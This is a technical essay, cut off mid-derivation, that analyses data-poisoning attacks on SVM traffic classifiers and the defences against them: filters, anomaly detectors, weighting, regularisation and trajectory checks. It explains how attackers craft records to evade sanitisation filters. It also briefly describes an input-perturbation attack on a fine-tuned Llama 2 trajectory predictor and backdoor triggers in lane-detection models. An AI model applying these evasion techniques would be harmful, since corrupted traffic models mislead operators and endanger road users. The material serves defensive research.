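Wang and colleagues posted their paper on 6 May 2025 and revised it nine days later. They still claim convergence to any attainable target in the revised abstract, and there seems to have been no correction or published reply. The gaps may be repairable, for example by assuming the weaker downhill property directly and returning to the permitted region after each step. But someone would still have to show that an SVM trained on traffic data has that property, which is close to showing that the attack works.

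## What the lane-change experiment shows, and what it means on the road

Wang and colleagues tested their semi-derivative attack on one lane-change classifier, with one target. They trained the classifier, a linear SVM, on part of the NGSIM US-101 data with the Python library scikit-learn. On clean data, its precision was 1.00, so practically every lane change it predicted was real, and its recall was 0.93, so it found 93% of the real ones. Its weights were −7.64 for lateral velocity and −13.34 for headway.

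The white-box attacker aimed to make these two weights equal, and did so by slightly changing the features of four records. A gradient attack moved towards the same target much more slowly and stopped after a few iterations without reaching it.

According to *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008), the US-101 positions come from eight cameras on top of a 154-metre building beside the freeway. Drivers could not have falsified them by misreporting their positions, so the simulation represents either tampering with stored files or an attack on some other dataset that vehicles report themselves. With self-reported data, a car that misreports its position along the lane would change both its own headway and that of the car behind, so it couldn't alter one record in isolation. The simulation leaves out this complication.

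### What equal weights do to the boundary

The ratio of the weights sets the slope of the boundary. In the clean classifier the ratio is 13.34/7.64, or 1.75, so a car whose headway is one standard deviation longer gets the same score if its lateral velocity is 1.75 standard deviations lower. After the attack the weights are equal, and the lateral velocity has to be only one standard deviation lower. On a plot of the two standardised features, the angle between the weight vector and the lateral-velocity axis falls from 60.2 to 45 degrees, so the boundary turns by about 15 degrees.

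If the old and new boundaries cross among the data, turning the boundary causes two kinds of error. When a car has plenty of room ahead, the classifier now needs less sideways drift to label it as changing lanes, which produces false detections. When a car is close behind another vehicle, the classifier needs more drift, so it misses some lane changes, even though these drivers have the most obvious reason to change lanes.

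The number of errors depends on how many records lie between the two boundaries. If records were spread evenly in all directions around the point where the boundaries cross, a 15.2-degree turn would reclassify about 8% of them, since the two wedges between the boundaries cover 30.4 of 360 degrees. If few records lie near the boundary, the turn could reclassify hardly any. Wang and colleagues don't report the offset *b* or the precision and recall after the attack, so we can't tell from their results which case applies.

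### Left and right

The negative weight on headway makes sense, because a car stuck behind another is more likely to change lanes. The negative weight on lateral velocity is odd. If the feature measured sideways speed regardless of direction, this weight would mean that drifting faster makes a lane change less likely.

Signed velocity would explain the weight. In the US-101 data, NGSIM measures sideways position from the left edge of the road, as *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2018) describes, so a car moving left has a negative lateral velocity. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept the sign, but they mention no absolute value when describing the feature, and the weight is consistent with a classifier that has learned to recognise changes to the left.

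Such a classifier can miss lane changes to the right even without an attack. Because it has a single straight boundary, a car drifting right gets a lower score the faster it drifts, so the classifier can detect the lane change only if a short headway outweighs the drift. The attack would make this worse because it increases the influence of lateral velocity relative to headway.

The recall of 0.93 is a little hard to reconcile with this. Shou, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 652 changes to the left and 136 to the right in 15 minutes on another NGSIM road, Interstate 80, in *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron*. *Intention-aware Long Horizon Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles using Dual LSTM Networks* (2019) reports 694 leftward changes out of 914 in a 45-minute recording of the same road. If the US-101 sample had a similar mix and the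 classifier missed every change to the right, its recall could not exceed 0.83 by the first count or 0.76 by the second. Perhaps the sample contained few rightward changes, or headway alone identified most of them.

Other researchers have avoided the problem. Shou and colleagues modelled only lane changes to the left because they had too few examples of other lane changes. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, use a predictor with separate classes for changing left, changing right and staying in lane.

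### How much is four records?

Wang and colleagues don't say how many records they trained on. The full US-101 dataset has 6,101 vehicle trajectories. For comparison, *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) cuts trajectories from Interstate 80 into two-second windows to get 5,295 examples, including 1,629 lane changes. Four records would be 0.08% of a dataset of 5,295, but 4% of a dataset of 100.

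The classifier's weights and *C* together set a minimum number of support vectors. In a trained SVM, the dual weights add up to ‖w‖² plus *C* times the total slack, and no single dual weight can exceed *C*. Here ‖w‖² is 7.64² + 13.34², or about 236. If *C* was 1, the default in scikit-learn, the classifier had at least 237 support vectors, and the four altered records were a tiny minority. If *C* was 100, three support vectors could have been enough, and the attacker may have altered all of them. The result would be much less surprising in the second case, but the paper doesn't give *C* either.

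The margin was narrow in both cases, at 2/15.4, or 0.13 standard deviations. Moving a record by a tenth of a standard deviation could take it most of the way across the margin, and a shift that small would be hard to see on a plot of the whole dataset.

Wang and colleagues call the changes slight but don't give the size of the budget δ. They also don't say whether they measured precision and recall on separate test data, or whether they ran the attack more than once. A second run might choose different records and need more of them, because the algorithm tries out each record in a random direction when it looks for the most influential one.

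### The truck-and-car classifier

Wang's dissertation reports an earlier attack with the same goal on the SVM that distinguishes trucks from cars. That SVM's clean weights were further apart, so the attack had to turn the boundary more than twice as far as in the lane-change experiment.

| | Lane changes | Trucks and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | −7.64 and −13.34 | −11.2 and −2.5 |
| Turn needed for equal weights | 15 degrees | 32 degrees |
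| Records altered | 4 | 6 |
| Errors after the attack | Not reported | Not reported |

When the attacker added records instead, the loss-difference attack of Suya and colleagues needed four, while the semi-derivative attack needed nine. However, those four records were at the edge of the permitted range of features.

The University Transportation Research Center's *Vehicle Classification Using Mobile Sensors* (2013), the original study of this classifier, used 52 samples from cars and 84 from trucks, each covering 15 to 20 minutes of driving, and trained on about half of them. If the attack used the same split, six records were about 9% of the training data, a far larger share than one traveller among thousands would contribute.

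The 2013 study also shows how much a dataset can depend on outsiders. Anonymous logistics companies supplied all of the truck data, so anyone with access to their files could have altered every example of one class.

Equal weights may not make this classifier worse. In the original study, measures of acceleration and deceleration were both among the most effective features. When two features carry much the same information, classifiers with quite different weights can sort nearly all vehicles the same way.

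### Changed weights, wrong classifications and unsafe outcomes

Both experiments show that an attacker can change a classifier's weights. It takes further evidence to show that the new weights cause wrong classifications, and more still to show that those errors make anyone less safe.

A classifier with equal weights can have almost any error rate. With both weights at zero, it puts every vehicle in the same class, but with both at −10 and a well-chosen offset, it might perform about as well as the clean one. An attacker who wanted errors would have to choose a target that causes them, and reaching that target might take many more records. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that degrading a model in general typically requires broad access to the data, while an attack on selected cases can succeed with a few well-chosen samples.

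The error rate also has to be weighed against how rare lane changes are. Suppose that a turned boundary misclassifies 1% of the lane-keeping records, and that these are 50 times as common as lane changes. For every 100 real changes, of which the classifier still finds 93, it now produces 50 false ones. Its precision falls from 1.00 to 0.65, although 99% of lane keeping is still classified correctly. (The 1% and the ratio of 50 are invented.)

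### In driver assistance

An automated car has less warning when it misses a lane change. This matters because lane changes cause nearly 5% of crashes and 7% of crash deaths, according to estimates cited by Shou and colleagues. They also describe two earlier SVM predictors that recognised lane changes 1.3 and 1.9 seconds in advance.

To see how much 1.9 seconds matters, suppose a car travelling 10 m/s slower than the automated car moves into its lane 30 metres ahead. If the automated car brakes at once, it needs a steady deceleration of 10²/(2 × 30), or 1.7 m/s², to match the other car's speed before the gap closes. If it starts 1.9 seconds later, only 11 metres are left and it needs 4.5 m/s². This is hard braking, though most cars can manage it on a dry road. With a speed difference of 5 m/s, the required deceleration rises only from 0.4 to 0.6 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.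 A missed prediction is therefore dangerous mainly when the gap is short and the speed difference large, or when the road is slippery.

Radar and cameras would normally detect a lane change that the classifier misses, because they keep measuring the distance to the other car whatever the classifier predicts. A planner could also use a simple rule that treats any car moving quickly towards the lane line as a likely cut-in. Poisoned training data would not affect this rule unless the engineers set its threshold from the same data.

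When an automated car wrongly detects a lane change, it slows down for a vehicle that is staying in its lane. *DTP-Attack* (2026) studies how to cause this error through evasion, by making a vehicle that is going straight appear about to change lanes. The main danger is a rear-end collision if the following driver doesn't expect the braking. Rules that limit how hard a car may brake on a prediction alone would reduce this danger but slow the response to real cut-ins.

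Smoothing the predictions over time would give only limited protection. Shou and colleagues tried two methods. A rolling average suppresses brief errors, but a shifted boundary can misclassify the same car in frame after frame, which makes the average wrong too. A more aggressive method extends each predicted lane change for several seconds, so it would make each false alarm last longer.

Wang and colleagues did not connect the poisoned classifier to a real or simulated vehicle, so any claim that their attack would cause crashes is an inference they did not test.

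### In traffic monitoring

A road operator could use a lane-change classifier to find stretches where weaving traffic slows a freeway. Missed or falsely detected lane changes would distort the counts, and the operator might then redesign the wrong junction. This would waste money and time, but the errors would not make any vehicle brake.

The errors would also be fairly easy to discover. The recorded lane number shows within seconds of each prediction whether the car changed lanes, so the operator can measure the classifier's accuracy continuously. An attacker who wanted to hide the errors would have to falsify the lane numbers too.

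A system that classifies vehicles as trucks or cars doesn't automatically get such an answer. Vehicle classification is used in transport planning and road design, so a persistent error could affect decisions for years. But the operator may have other sensors to compare against. According to the 2013 report, New York State did all its vehicle classification with axle sensors at the time. If a phone-based classifier counted far too few trucks, its counts would differ from those of the axle sensors wherever both covered the same road.

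### Would the attack carry over to other models?

The classifier uses the poisoned boundary for every vehicle it classifies after training, so in this sense the attack carries over to unseen data. The number of those vehicles it would misclassify is unknown without test results from after the attack.

The same four records are much less certain to corrupt a different model, even another SVM. In the one-feature example, moving the lane change at 0.8 m/s to 0.65 lowers the boundary from 0.5 to 0.425. If the training data also contain a genuine lane change at 0.6 m/s, and *C* is high enough, the boundary is at 0.4 and the same alteration doesn't move it, because the record is outside the margin both before and after it is altered. An attack that moves a few support vectors therefore depends on knowing which records those are.

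Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on the neural networks that now do best at lane-change prediction, which differ even more from the support vector machine they attacked. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* reports that attackers can manipulate deep traffic-forecasting models through a small set of road sensors. But the survey counts false inputs to a running model as poisoning, so this doesn't establish that altering a few training records would be enough.

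The evidence of poisoning is better for a related task, detecting painted lane lines in camera images. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) considers deep models trained on poisoned images. The attacker wants a model that works normally until a trigger appears in the picture, then shifts the lane lines sideways, rotates them or fails to detect them. Deep driving models can therefore be targets for poisoning, but this attack relies on planted triggers and has little in common with slightly altering records near an SVM's margin.

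The closest evidence on lane-change prediction concerns evasion. Wang and Liu fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on the highD data to predict a car's path and lane changes. They altered the model's input by changing a single feature of the surrounding vehicles, such as lateral velocity. The attack needed no access to the model's internals. The F1 score for lane changes, which combines precision and recall, fell by 12%, and the error in predicted positions rose by 29%.

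More fine-tuning seemed to make the model more vulnerable, while training it to explain its reasoning before answering made it more resistant. These results show that a far larger model can be sensitive to small, plausible errors in traffic data, but not what would happen if those errors were in the training set among thousands of correct examples.

### The record of real incidents

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* states that people have already carried out such attacks in practice to show the damage they could do. Most of its examples are attacks on live sensors, such as counterfeit satellite signals, replayed laser scans and bright light aimed at a camera. It also includes an attack on training data, in which false traffic signs enter the training set of a vehicle's vision system, but this was a research demonstration.

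Wang's dissertation lists several real cyberattacks on transport. A former employee of a Texas car dealer remotely disabled more than 100 vehicles. An attacker later took over 70% of 187 traffic and security cameras in Washington, D.C., and demanded a ransom. The NotPetya worm cost FedEx an estimated $300 million in 2017. These incidents show that people with a grudge or a financial motive do attack transport systems. But in each case they disabled equipment or disrupted operations, which has an immediate effect and doesn't require anyone to retrain a model.

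Neither work documents a real case of someone poisoning the training data of a traffic model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because poisoning, unlike a ransom demand, can go unnoticed. An engineer whose retrained classifier performed badly would probably suspect a faulty sensor first. The lack of documented cases also leaves no track record from which to estimate how likely such an attack is. The survey recommends assessing risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, but it identifies only one study, by Feng and colleagues, that had tried to do so for attacks of this kind on transport.

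## Finding poisoned records by how they look

An operator who distrusts some training data can search it for suspicious records and remove or correct them before training. Researchers call this sanitisation. It works only if poisoned records look different from clean ones, but the attacker in the lane-change experiment altered just four records, each by a small amount.

### Stealth depends on the detector

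Wang and colleagues consider an attack stealthy if it stays within the perturbation budget, and they did not test whether a detector would find the altered records. An operator can't use their measure because computing the distance from the clean data requires having those data, and an operator who had them would train on them instead.

Most filters instead give each record a score for how unusual it is and discard the records above a threshold. A record is stealthy towards one filter if its score stays below that filter's threshold, but another filter may still flag it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that their planted records pass automated filters but might look odd to a human expert, while other attacks produce records that fool the expert but stand out statistically.

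This matters for risk estimates because *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* counts stealth among the factors that make an attack likely. An attack that has got past only a weak filter should get a lower rating than one that has got past several good ones.

Unusual records often have causes other than poisoning. Suppose the training data contain a "no change" record with a lateral speed of 1.5 m/s. The driver may have swerved around debris without leaving the lane, the camera may have misplaced the car by 15 centimetres, or someone may have planted the record. It is an outlier in all three cases, and its lateral speed and headway do not show which case applies. A careful attacker also avoids creating outliers.

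Removing genuine outliers can do as much harm as adding poisoned records. If a filter removes the genuine lane change at 0.8 m/s from the one-feature example, the closest records with opposite labels are then at 0.2 and 1.0 m/s, so the boundary rises from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s. With *C* at 10, an attacker causes exactly the same shift by planting a "no change" record at 0.9 m/s.

### How noisy positions hide small changes

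Lateral speed is hard to check because dividing by 0.1 seconds magnifies position errors. An error of 0.1 metres adds 1 m/s, which is more than the 0.9 m/s average of a car that moves 3.6 metres sideways in four seconds.

Both positions used to calculate the speed contain errors. If these errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the speed error has a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s. A filter that allows for three standard deviations of noise therefore accepts speeds up to 4.2 m/s from the true value, so the attacker could choose almost any realistic lateral speed without the filter flagging it.

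Engineers can reduce the noise by comparing positions one second apart. The same position errors then produce a speed error with a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s, so the filter can be ten times stricter. This also weakens the simplest attack, because a single position that is wrong by 0.1 metres changes the speed by 0.1 m/s instead of 1 m/s. But the classifier responds later to the start of a lane change, and an attacker can still shift a whole series of positions gradually.

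### Distance from the class centre

One of the simplest filters that Koh and colleagues test has four steps:

1. Average the features of all records in each class to find the class centre.
2. Measure how far each record lies from the centre of its own class.
3. Discard the furthest records, for example 5% of each class.
4. Train the SVM on the rest.

A variant, the slab filter, measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres. It can catch a record that is unusual in that direction even when its overall distance from its class centre is ordinary.

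In the one-feature example, the two lane-keeping records are centred at 0.15 m/s. If an attacker plants a "no change" record at 1.5 m/s, the centre moves to 0.6. The planted record is still the furthest from the centre, so the filter discards it first. But if the attacker plants three such records, the centre moves to 0.96 and the two genuine records are now the furthest from it.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) therefore distinguishes fixed filters, which poisoned data cannot influence, from data-dependent ones, which the attacker can target along with the model. An operator who has clean initial data that the attacker cannot alter, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes, can build a fixed filter from it. That paper proves that, for models that learn from a stream of data, a strict enough filter can make some target models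 unreachable, however many records the attacker submits.

Centre-based filters worked well on one of the datasets used by Koh and colleagues, where a linear SVM separates the digits 1 and 7. With both the distance filter and the slab filter in place, their attack barely affected the SVM when planted records equalled 3% of the clean data. Without the slab filter, planted records equal to 1% of the clean data raised the error from 0.7% to about 4%. The distance filter was also essential, because without it a planted record could lie arbitrarily far from the centre.

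These filters always discard records, even when nobody has poisoned the data. Removing 5% of each class from the Interstate 80 dataset of 5,295 examples would discard about 265 records. If an attacker had altered four, at least 261 of the discarded records would be unaltered.

### Distance and labels of the nearest neighbours

A filter can measure how far each record is from its nearest neighbours instead of from a class centre. Koh and colleagues use the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour and discard the most isolated records. A tight group of planted records passes this test because the records are close to one another. Trajectory data make such groups easy to create, since a second of steady driving can produce ten similar records.

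A nearest-neighbour label check compares each record's label with the labels of the records closest to it. If most of those labels differ from the record's own, the operator corrects or removes the label. This check suits label flips because a flipped record usually sits among records of its true class.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes a label-flip attack and a defence of this kind. According to Ramirez and colleagues, the attack multiplied the classification error by 6.0 on handwritten digits, 4.5 on spam and 2.8 on breast-cancer data. The 2018 paper reports that its neighbour check reduced the damage to linear classifiers.

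The check is less useful against small changes to features. In the one-feature example, an attacker can lower the boundary to 0.425 m/s by moving the lane change at 0.8 m/s to 0.65. The altered record's nearest neighbour is the other lane change, at 1.0 m/s, so its label looks correct. If the attacker moves the record to 0.4 instead, its nearest neighbour is a lane-keeping record and the check flags it. The check therefore limits how far the attacker can move the record, but the attacker can still shift the boundary.

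In real datasets, clean records from the two classes also mix near the boundary between them. A strict label check would flag many of these records, which are the ones an SVM depends on most.

### Loss and validation error

Another filter trains a model on all the data and discards the records that the model fits worst, but the poison has already affected this model. In the one-feature example with *C* at 10, planting a "no change" record at 1.5 m/s moves the boundary to between 1.1 and 1.2 m/s. The planted record and the genuine lane change at 0.8 m/s then both have a hinge loss between 1.3 and 1.4, so the filter could discard either.

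An operator with some trusted validation data can avoid judging records by a poisoned model. The operator trains the classifier with and without a given record, compares the errors on the validation data, and rejects the record if including it increases the error. This would catch the single record at 1.5 m/s, because the classifier misses both genuine lane changes when trained with it and neither when trained without it.

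Two identical planted records can defeat the test. With both in the training data, the best SVM predicts "no change" for every vehicle. Removing one puts the boundary between 1.1 and 1.2 m/s again, but the classifier still misses both lane changes. Since removing either record leaves the error unchanged, both pass the test. Adding each record separately to a small trusted training set would reveal them, but this requires trusted training data as well.

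The test is also insensitive to subtle changes. With thousands of training records, altering one may not move the boundary past any validation example. The lane-change attacker wanted equal weights, which don't necessarily increase the error.

### One-class SVMs and isolation forests

Engineers often use general anomaly detectors that learn what normal data look like. One such detector, the one-class SVM, draws a boundary around most of its training data, leaving a chosen share outside, and flags new records that fall beyond the boundary.

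An isolation forest picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this on each part until every record is alone. It builds many trees this way and flags the records that took the fewest cuts to isolate, on average. If an attacker adds a record at 1.5 m/s to the four at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 m/s, the first cut isolates it 36% of the time, because the gap below it covers 0.5 m/s of the 1.4 m/s range. If the attacker instead moves the record at 0.8 m/s to 0.65 m/s, no single cut can isolate it, because it still has records on both sides.

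Wang tested both detectors on the poisoned truck-and-car data. He trained them on the clean data, an advantage few operators would have, and they still failed to detect the altered records. He doesn't report their thresholds or false alarm rates, so we can't tell whether stricter settings would have worked.

This result makes sense because both detectors normally ignore labels. Unless an engineer trains one for each class, a truck record can move towards the cars without leaving the region the detector classifies as normal. The attacker had not even designed the changes to evade these detectors. Wang's dissertation also reports that an isolation forest worked against other attacks once its inputs included comparisons with secure roadside data, so the choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of detector.

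### Giving suspicious records less weight

Discarding a record on weak evidence is drastic. In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020) keep every record but reduce the influence of suspicious ones. They give each record a weight β between 0.1 and 1, which changes both the SVM's penalty for the record's slack and the cap on the record's dual weight from *C* to *C*β.

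To choose β, they use local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how the number of neighbours grows with distance from a record. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to its *k* nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of them, the estimate is

LID = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ / r_max)

A record with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has an LID of 1.7. A record far from a cluster might have neighbours at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, which gives an LID of 10.5. High values therefore tend to mark records that lie apart from the group they are measured against.

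The full method has four steps:

1. Replace ordinary distances with ones derived from an RBF kernel, which can separate the classes better.
2. Calculate each record's LID among records with the same label, and divide it by its LID among records with the other label.
3. Estimate how much more likely this ratio is for a clean record than for an attacked one.
4. Convert the result into a weight, and train the SVM with these weights.

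A flipped record lies far from its recorded class and close to the other, so its ratio tends to be high and its weight low. In the one-feature example with *C* at 10, suppose the planted record at 1.5 m/s gets the minimum weight of 0.1. Its dual weight then can't exceed 1, and the boundary stays at 0.5 m/s. But if the method wrongly gives the minimum weight to the genuine lane change at 0.8 m/s in the clean data, the boundary moves to 0.6 m/s, as it would if a filter removed that record.

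Weerasinghe and colleagues tested the method on five benchmark datasets and a simulated radio network, with up to 30% of the training data attacked. The attacks included label flips and altered features. The weights reduced classification error by 10% on average.

However, the third step requires examples of both clean and attacked records. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that an operator could simulate an attack, rely on domain knowledge or have an expert identify some attacked records. An operator who simulates label flips may learn to recognise those and miss small shifts in lateral speed. The training sets were small, mostly 500 records, so poisoning 30% of a set meant 150 bad records, which form a much easier pattern to find than four bad records would.

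### Attacks designed around a filter

Many filters look effective because researchers test them against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that common filters assume poison lies far from clean data, so attackers can easily break these filters by placing poisoned points close together or optimising the points to evade detection. Koh and colleagues demonstrated both approaches against five filters: the two based on class centres, the loss filter, the neighbour-distance filter, and one that discards records that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data.

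Their attacks combine three ideas. The first is to concentrate the planted records in a few places, so that they act as one another's neighbours. In principle, this doesn't weaken the attack. For a two-class SVM and a fixed filter whose permitted regions have no holes or dents, Koh and colleagues prove that any model an attacker can produce with many different planted records, the attacker can also produce with copies of only two, one from each class. The proof allows fractional copies. An operator could remove exact duplicates, but the attacker can disguise them with a little random noise.

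Concentrating the planted records doesn't get them past filters based on class centres, because a small share of planted records hardly moves the centres. The attacker therefore searches for the most damaging records that stay within those filters' thresholds.

To get past the loss filter, the attacker chooses a "decoy" model that has a high test error but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then plants only records that have a low loss under the decoy. If training produces a model close to the decoy, the planted records have a low loss under that model too, so the filter keeps them.

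The table gives the results for linear SVMs with planted records equal to 3% of the clean data. Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the last column shows the error under the filter that worked best.

| Dataset | Features | Error on clean data (%) | Error after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam email) | 5,116 | 2.9 | 23.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 89,527 | 11.9 | 29.2 |
| Dogfish (images) | 2,048 | 1.3 | about 8 |
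| Digits 1 and 7 | 784 | 0.7 | little change |

Earlier attacks were much less effective. The basic gradient attack could not push the Enron error above 10%, and an older attack that planted high-loss records also reached only 10% because the loss filter removed many of them. The filters therefore help against a careless attacker. On Enron, the neighbour-distance filter and the filter based on patterns of variation gave no protection beyond that of the other filters.

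The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the operator used a training algorithm or loss function the attacker didn't expect, the loss filter reduced the damage significantly, though the attacks still got past the other filters. Keeping some details of training secret may therefore help, but relying on it would be unwise.

The large errors on Enron and IMDB are a reason to take care in how filters are tested. Because those datasets have thousands of features, the errors are little help in estimating how many lane changes a poisoned two-feature classifier would miss.

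Koh and colleagues conclude that researchers must test a defence against attacks designed to beat it, a practice now usually called adaptive testing. For a traffic filter, this means giving a simulated attacker the filter's rules and threshold, then searching for the most damaging records that pass. If the operator would compute class centres from possibly poisoned data, the test has to do so too. Testers should also count the honest records the filter discards, because a filter can stop any attack by discarding nearly everything.

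The size of the attack also matters. On the digits 1 and 7, 3% poison had little effect, but *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an attack that, according to Koh and colleagues, raised the error by 39 percentage points with 30% poison. The attack worked by moving the class centres until the slab filter stopped working.

### Checking whole trajectories

A record with only lateral speed and headway leaves out most of what could reveal a false movement. The original trajectory also contains positions over time and the movements of nearby vehicles. An operator who has the trajectory can check whether reported speeds match changes in position, whether accelerations are possible, and whether two cars overlap. The operator can also recompute the features from the stored positions, which would reveal changes made only to the features.

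Suppose a car drives straight and someone moves a single recorded position 0.1 metres to the left. The computed lateral speed is 1 m/s to the left, then 1 m/s to the right a tenth of a second later. That implies a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than an ordinary car's tyres can produce. A two-feature record shows only a car drifting at 1 m/s. A recording error creates the same pattern, so the check can't identify who or what caused a false position, but finding the false position is often enough for training.

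An attacker can avoid the impossible acceleration by spreading the change over more time. A false drift of 0.3 metres over one second needs an acceleration of only 1.2 m/s² if the car speeds up sideways for the first half-second and slows down for the second. Its lateral speed peaks at 0.6 m/s, which is above the clean boundary in the one-feature example.

In *WIP*, a paper presented at the VehicleSec symposium in February 2024, Ying, Feng and colleagues make the same criticism of simple plausibility checks. They say checks on speed and location cannot identify attacks designed to be consistent with vehicle dynamics. Their detector summarises a complete trajectory using features such as average speed, variation in acceleration and how quickly the vehicle's heading changes. A classifier then labels the trajectory normal or false.

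They trained it on two kinds of simulated attack. In the first, a car falsely reports that it is slowing down, so that a traffic signal expects it later than it will arrive. The attacker chooses speeds and positions that keep acceleration smooth and maintain a safe distance from other cars. In the second, false satellite positions make an automated vehicle drift sideways, slowly at first and then exponentially faster.

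The data consisted of 1,000 normal and 740 false trajectories, with 20% held out for testing. An SVM detector caught 144 of the 145 false trajectories in the test set and wrongly flagged 7 of the 203 normal ones. A decision tree and a random forest made no mistakes. The three detectors also caught all 2,957 trajectories from six attacks absent from the training data.

These results are much better than any filter achieved on two-feature records, but the test was easier in some ways. The six new attacks included fairly crude ones, such as random positions, unusually high acceleration and false emergency braking. Ying and colleagues left a comparison with standard plausibility checks for later work, and they did not test an attacker who optimises against the detector. The decision tree and random forest used only two features, average speed and variation in the rate of turning, so an attacker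 who knew this could try to match both.

All the driving was simulated, which avoids the problem of noisy positions. Camera errors of 0.1 metres could make a car in a clean record appear to twitch from side to side, and a detector trained on smooth simulated driving might flag the record. Training on noisier data would reduce these false alarms but would also let an attacker alter records more without being flagged.

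The drift attack also shows why a deviation that is harmless on the road can matter in training data. In the attack's early stage, most false positions are within 0.2 metres of the true ones, with a standard deviation of 0.048 metres, and Ying and colleagues reasonably ignore the effect on neighbouring traffic. If these deviations were independent from one record to the next, they would add an error of about 0.7 m/s to lateral speeds computed over 0.1 seconds.

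Newer detectors, such as Zhang's and the physics-guided network for abnormal lane changes, use more physics. Both were designed for live data, but an operator could try similar methods on stored data before training. This would be easier in one respect, because the detector could use the whole trajectory instead of having to decide before the manoeuvre ends.

False alarms would still take up much of the operator's time. If the SVM detector of Ying and colleagues kept its 3.4% false alarm rate on the 6,101 trajectories in the US-101 dataset, it would flag about 210 genuine ones. If four vehicles had supplied poisoned records and the detector caught them all, the operator would have to review more than 50 genuine trajectories for each poisoned one.

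## Training methods that limit the damage

Ordinary training treats any altered record that a filter misses as genuine. Some defences therefore change the training method to limit the harm these records can do. A classifier is robust to poisoning in this sense if its output changes by no more than a stated amount whenever the poisoning stays within a stated limit.

The weakest evidence of robustness is that a classifier withstood the attacks researchers tried, since a better attack might still succeed. A bound on the loss covers every attack within the budget, but it limits only the average, so the classifier could still fail badly on a few vehicles. A certificate for one prediction proves that no poisoning within the budget can change the class assigned to a particular vehicle. That class may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable.

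A certificate for one prediction can be useful even to an operator who has only the poisoned data. Suppose it proves that changing up to ten labels in those data would not change the prediction. If the attacker flipped at most ten labels, restoring them is one of the changes the proof covers, so a classifier trained on the clean data would have made the same prediction.

### A smaller C

The simplest way to limit a record's influence is to lower *C*, the upper bound on its dual weight. Lowering *C* strengthens regularisation, the penalty on large weights, relative to the penalty on training errors.

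Suppose the training data contain 100 copies of each of the four records in the one-feature example, and an attacker changes one lane-change record from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s. If *C* is 50, the boundary drops from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s, even though the other 399 records are unaltered. If *C* is 10, the SVM leaves the altered record misclassified and the boundary stays at 0.5 m/s.

A smaller *C* can make other attacks easier, though. An attacker who plants "no change" records at 1.5 m/s in the same data needs 46 of them to push the boundary to 0.6 m/s when *C* is 10, but only 27 when *C* is 0.1. Lowering *C* also lowers the cap on honest records, so the genuine lane changes at 0.8 m/s reach their caps sooner.

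A low *C* can also ruin the classifier without any attack, especially when lane changes are rare. Suppose there are 5,000 lane-keeping records, half at 0.1 m/s and half at 0.2 m/s, and 100 lane changes, half at 0.8 m/s and half at 1.0 m/s. With *C* at 1, the boundary is at 0.5 m/s and every record is on the correct side. With *C* at 0.01, the 100 lane changes have too little combined weight, and the SVM predicts "no change" for all of them, though its accuracy is still 98%. An engineer can compensate by giving lane changes a higher *C*, but this also raises the cap on the weight of any poisoned record labelled as a lane change.

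An attacker can also influence the choice of *C*. In the example with the altered record at 0.4 m/s, an engineer might compare settings on validation data that contain another altered record like it. *C* = 50 would match that record's label and *C* = 10 would not, so the engineer would pick *C* = 50, which suits the attacker. Choosing *C* with trusted validation data avoids this problem.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) cites two papers by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues on regularisation against poisoning. The 2021 paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, states its main condition in its title. The other analyses regularisation as part of a bilevel problem, which makes sense because the best *C* depends on the poisoned data, and the effect of those data depends in turn on *C*.

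A cautious rule is to accept slightly lower validation accuracy in return for a smaller *C*. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did this for the simulated datasets in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, choosing the smallest *C* whose accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best.

### Lipschitz bounds as a design aim

Wang studies the Lipschitz properties of traffic models partly to find ways to defend them in advance. Since altering the data by a total distance δ can change a model's parameters by at most *K*δ, where *K* is its Lipschitz constant, an engineer could try to design models with a small *K*. The bound on the queue model's slope helps with this because it weakens the most damaging changes.

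A finite *K* does not protect the classifier if *K*δ is larger than the change the attacker wants. The lane-change classifier's clean weights were 4.0 away from the nearest pair of equal weights, and the attack made the weights equal, so *K*δ must have been at least 4.0. If the attacker moved each of the four records by a tenth of a standard deviation, for example, δ was 0.2 and *K* was at least 20.

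For an SVM, it is also possible to bound the effect of a given number of records. Treat the offset as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and penalise it like the others. Adding one record can then move the weight vector by at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the greatest permitted length of a record's feature list. The slope of one record's hinge loss is at most *R*, and the penalty ½‖w‖² resists any move in proportion to its length. Altering a record amounts to removing it and adding another, so *m* altered records give

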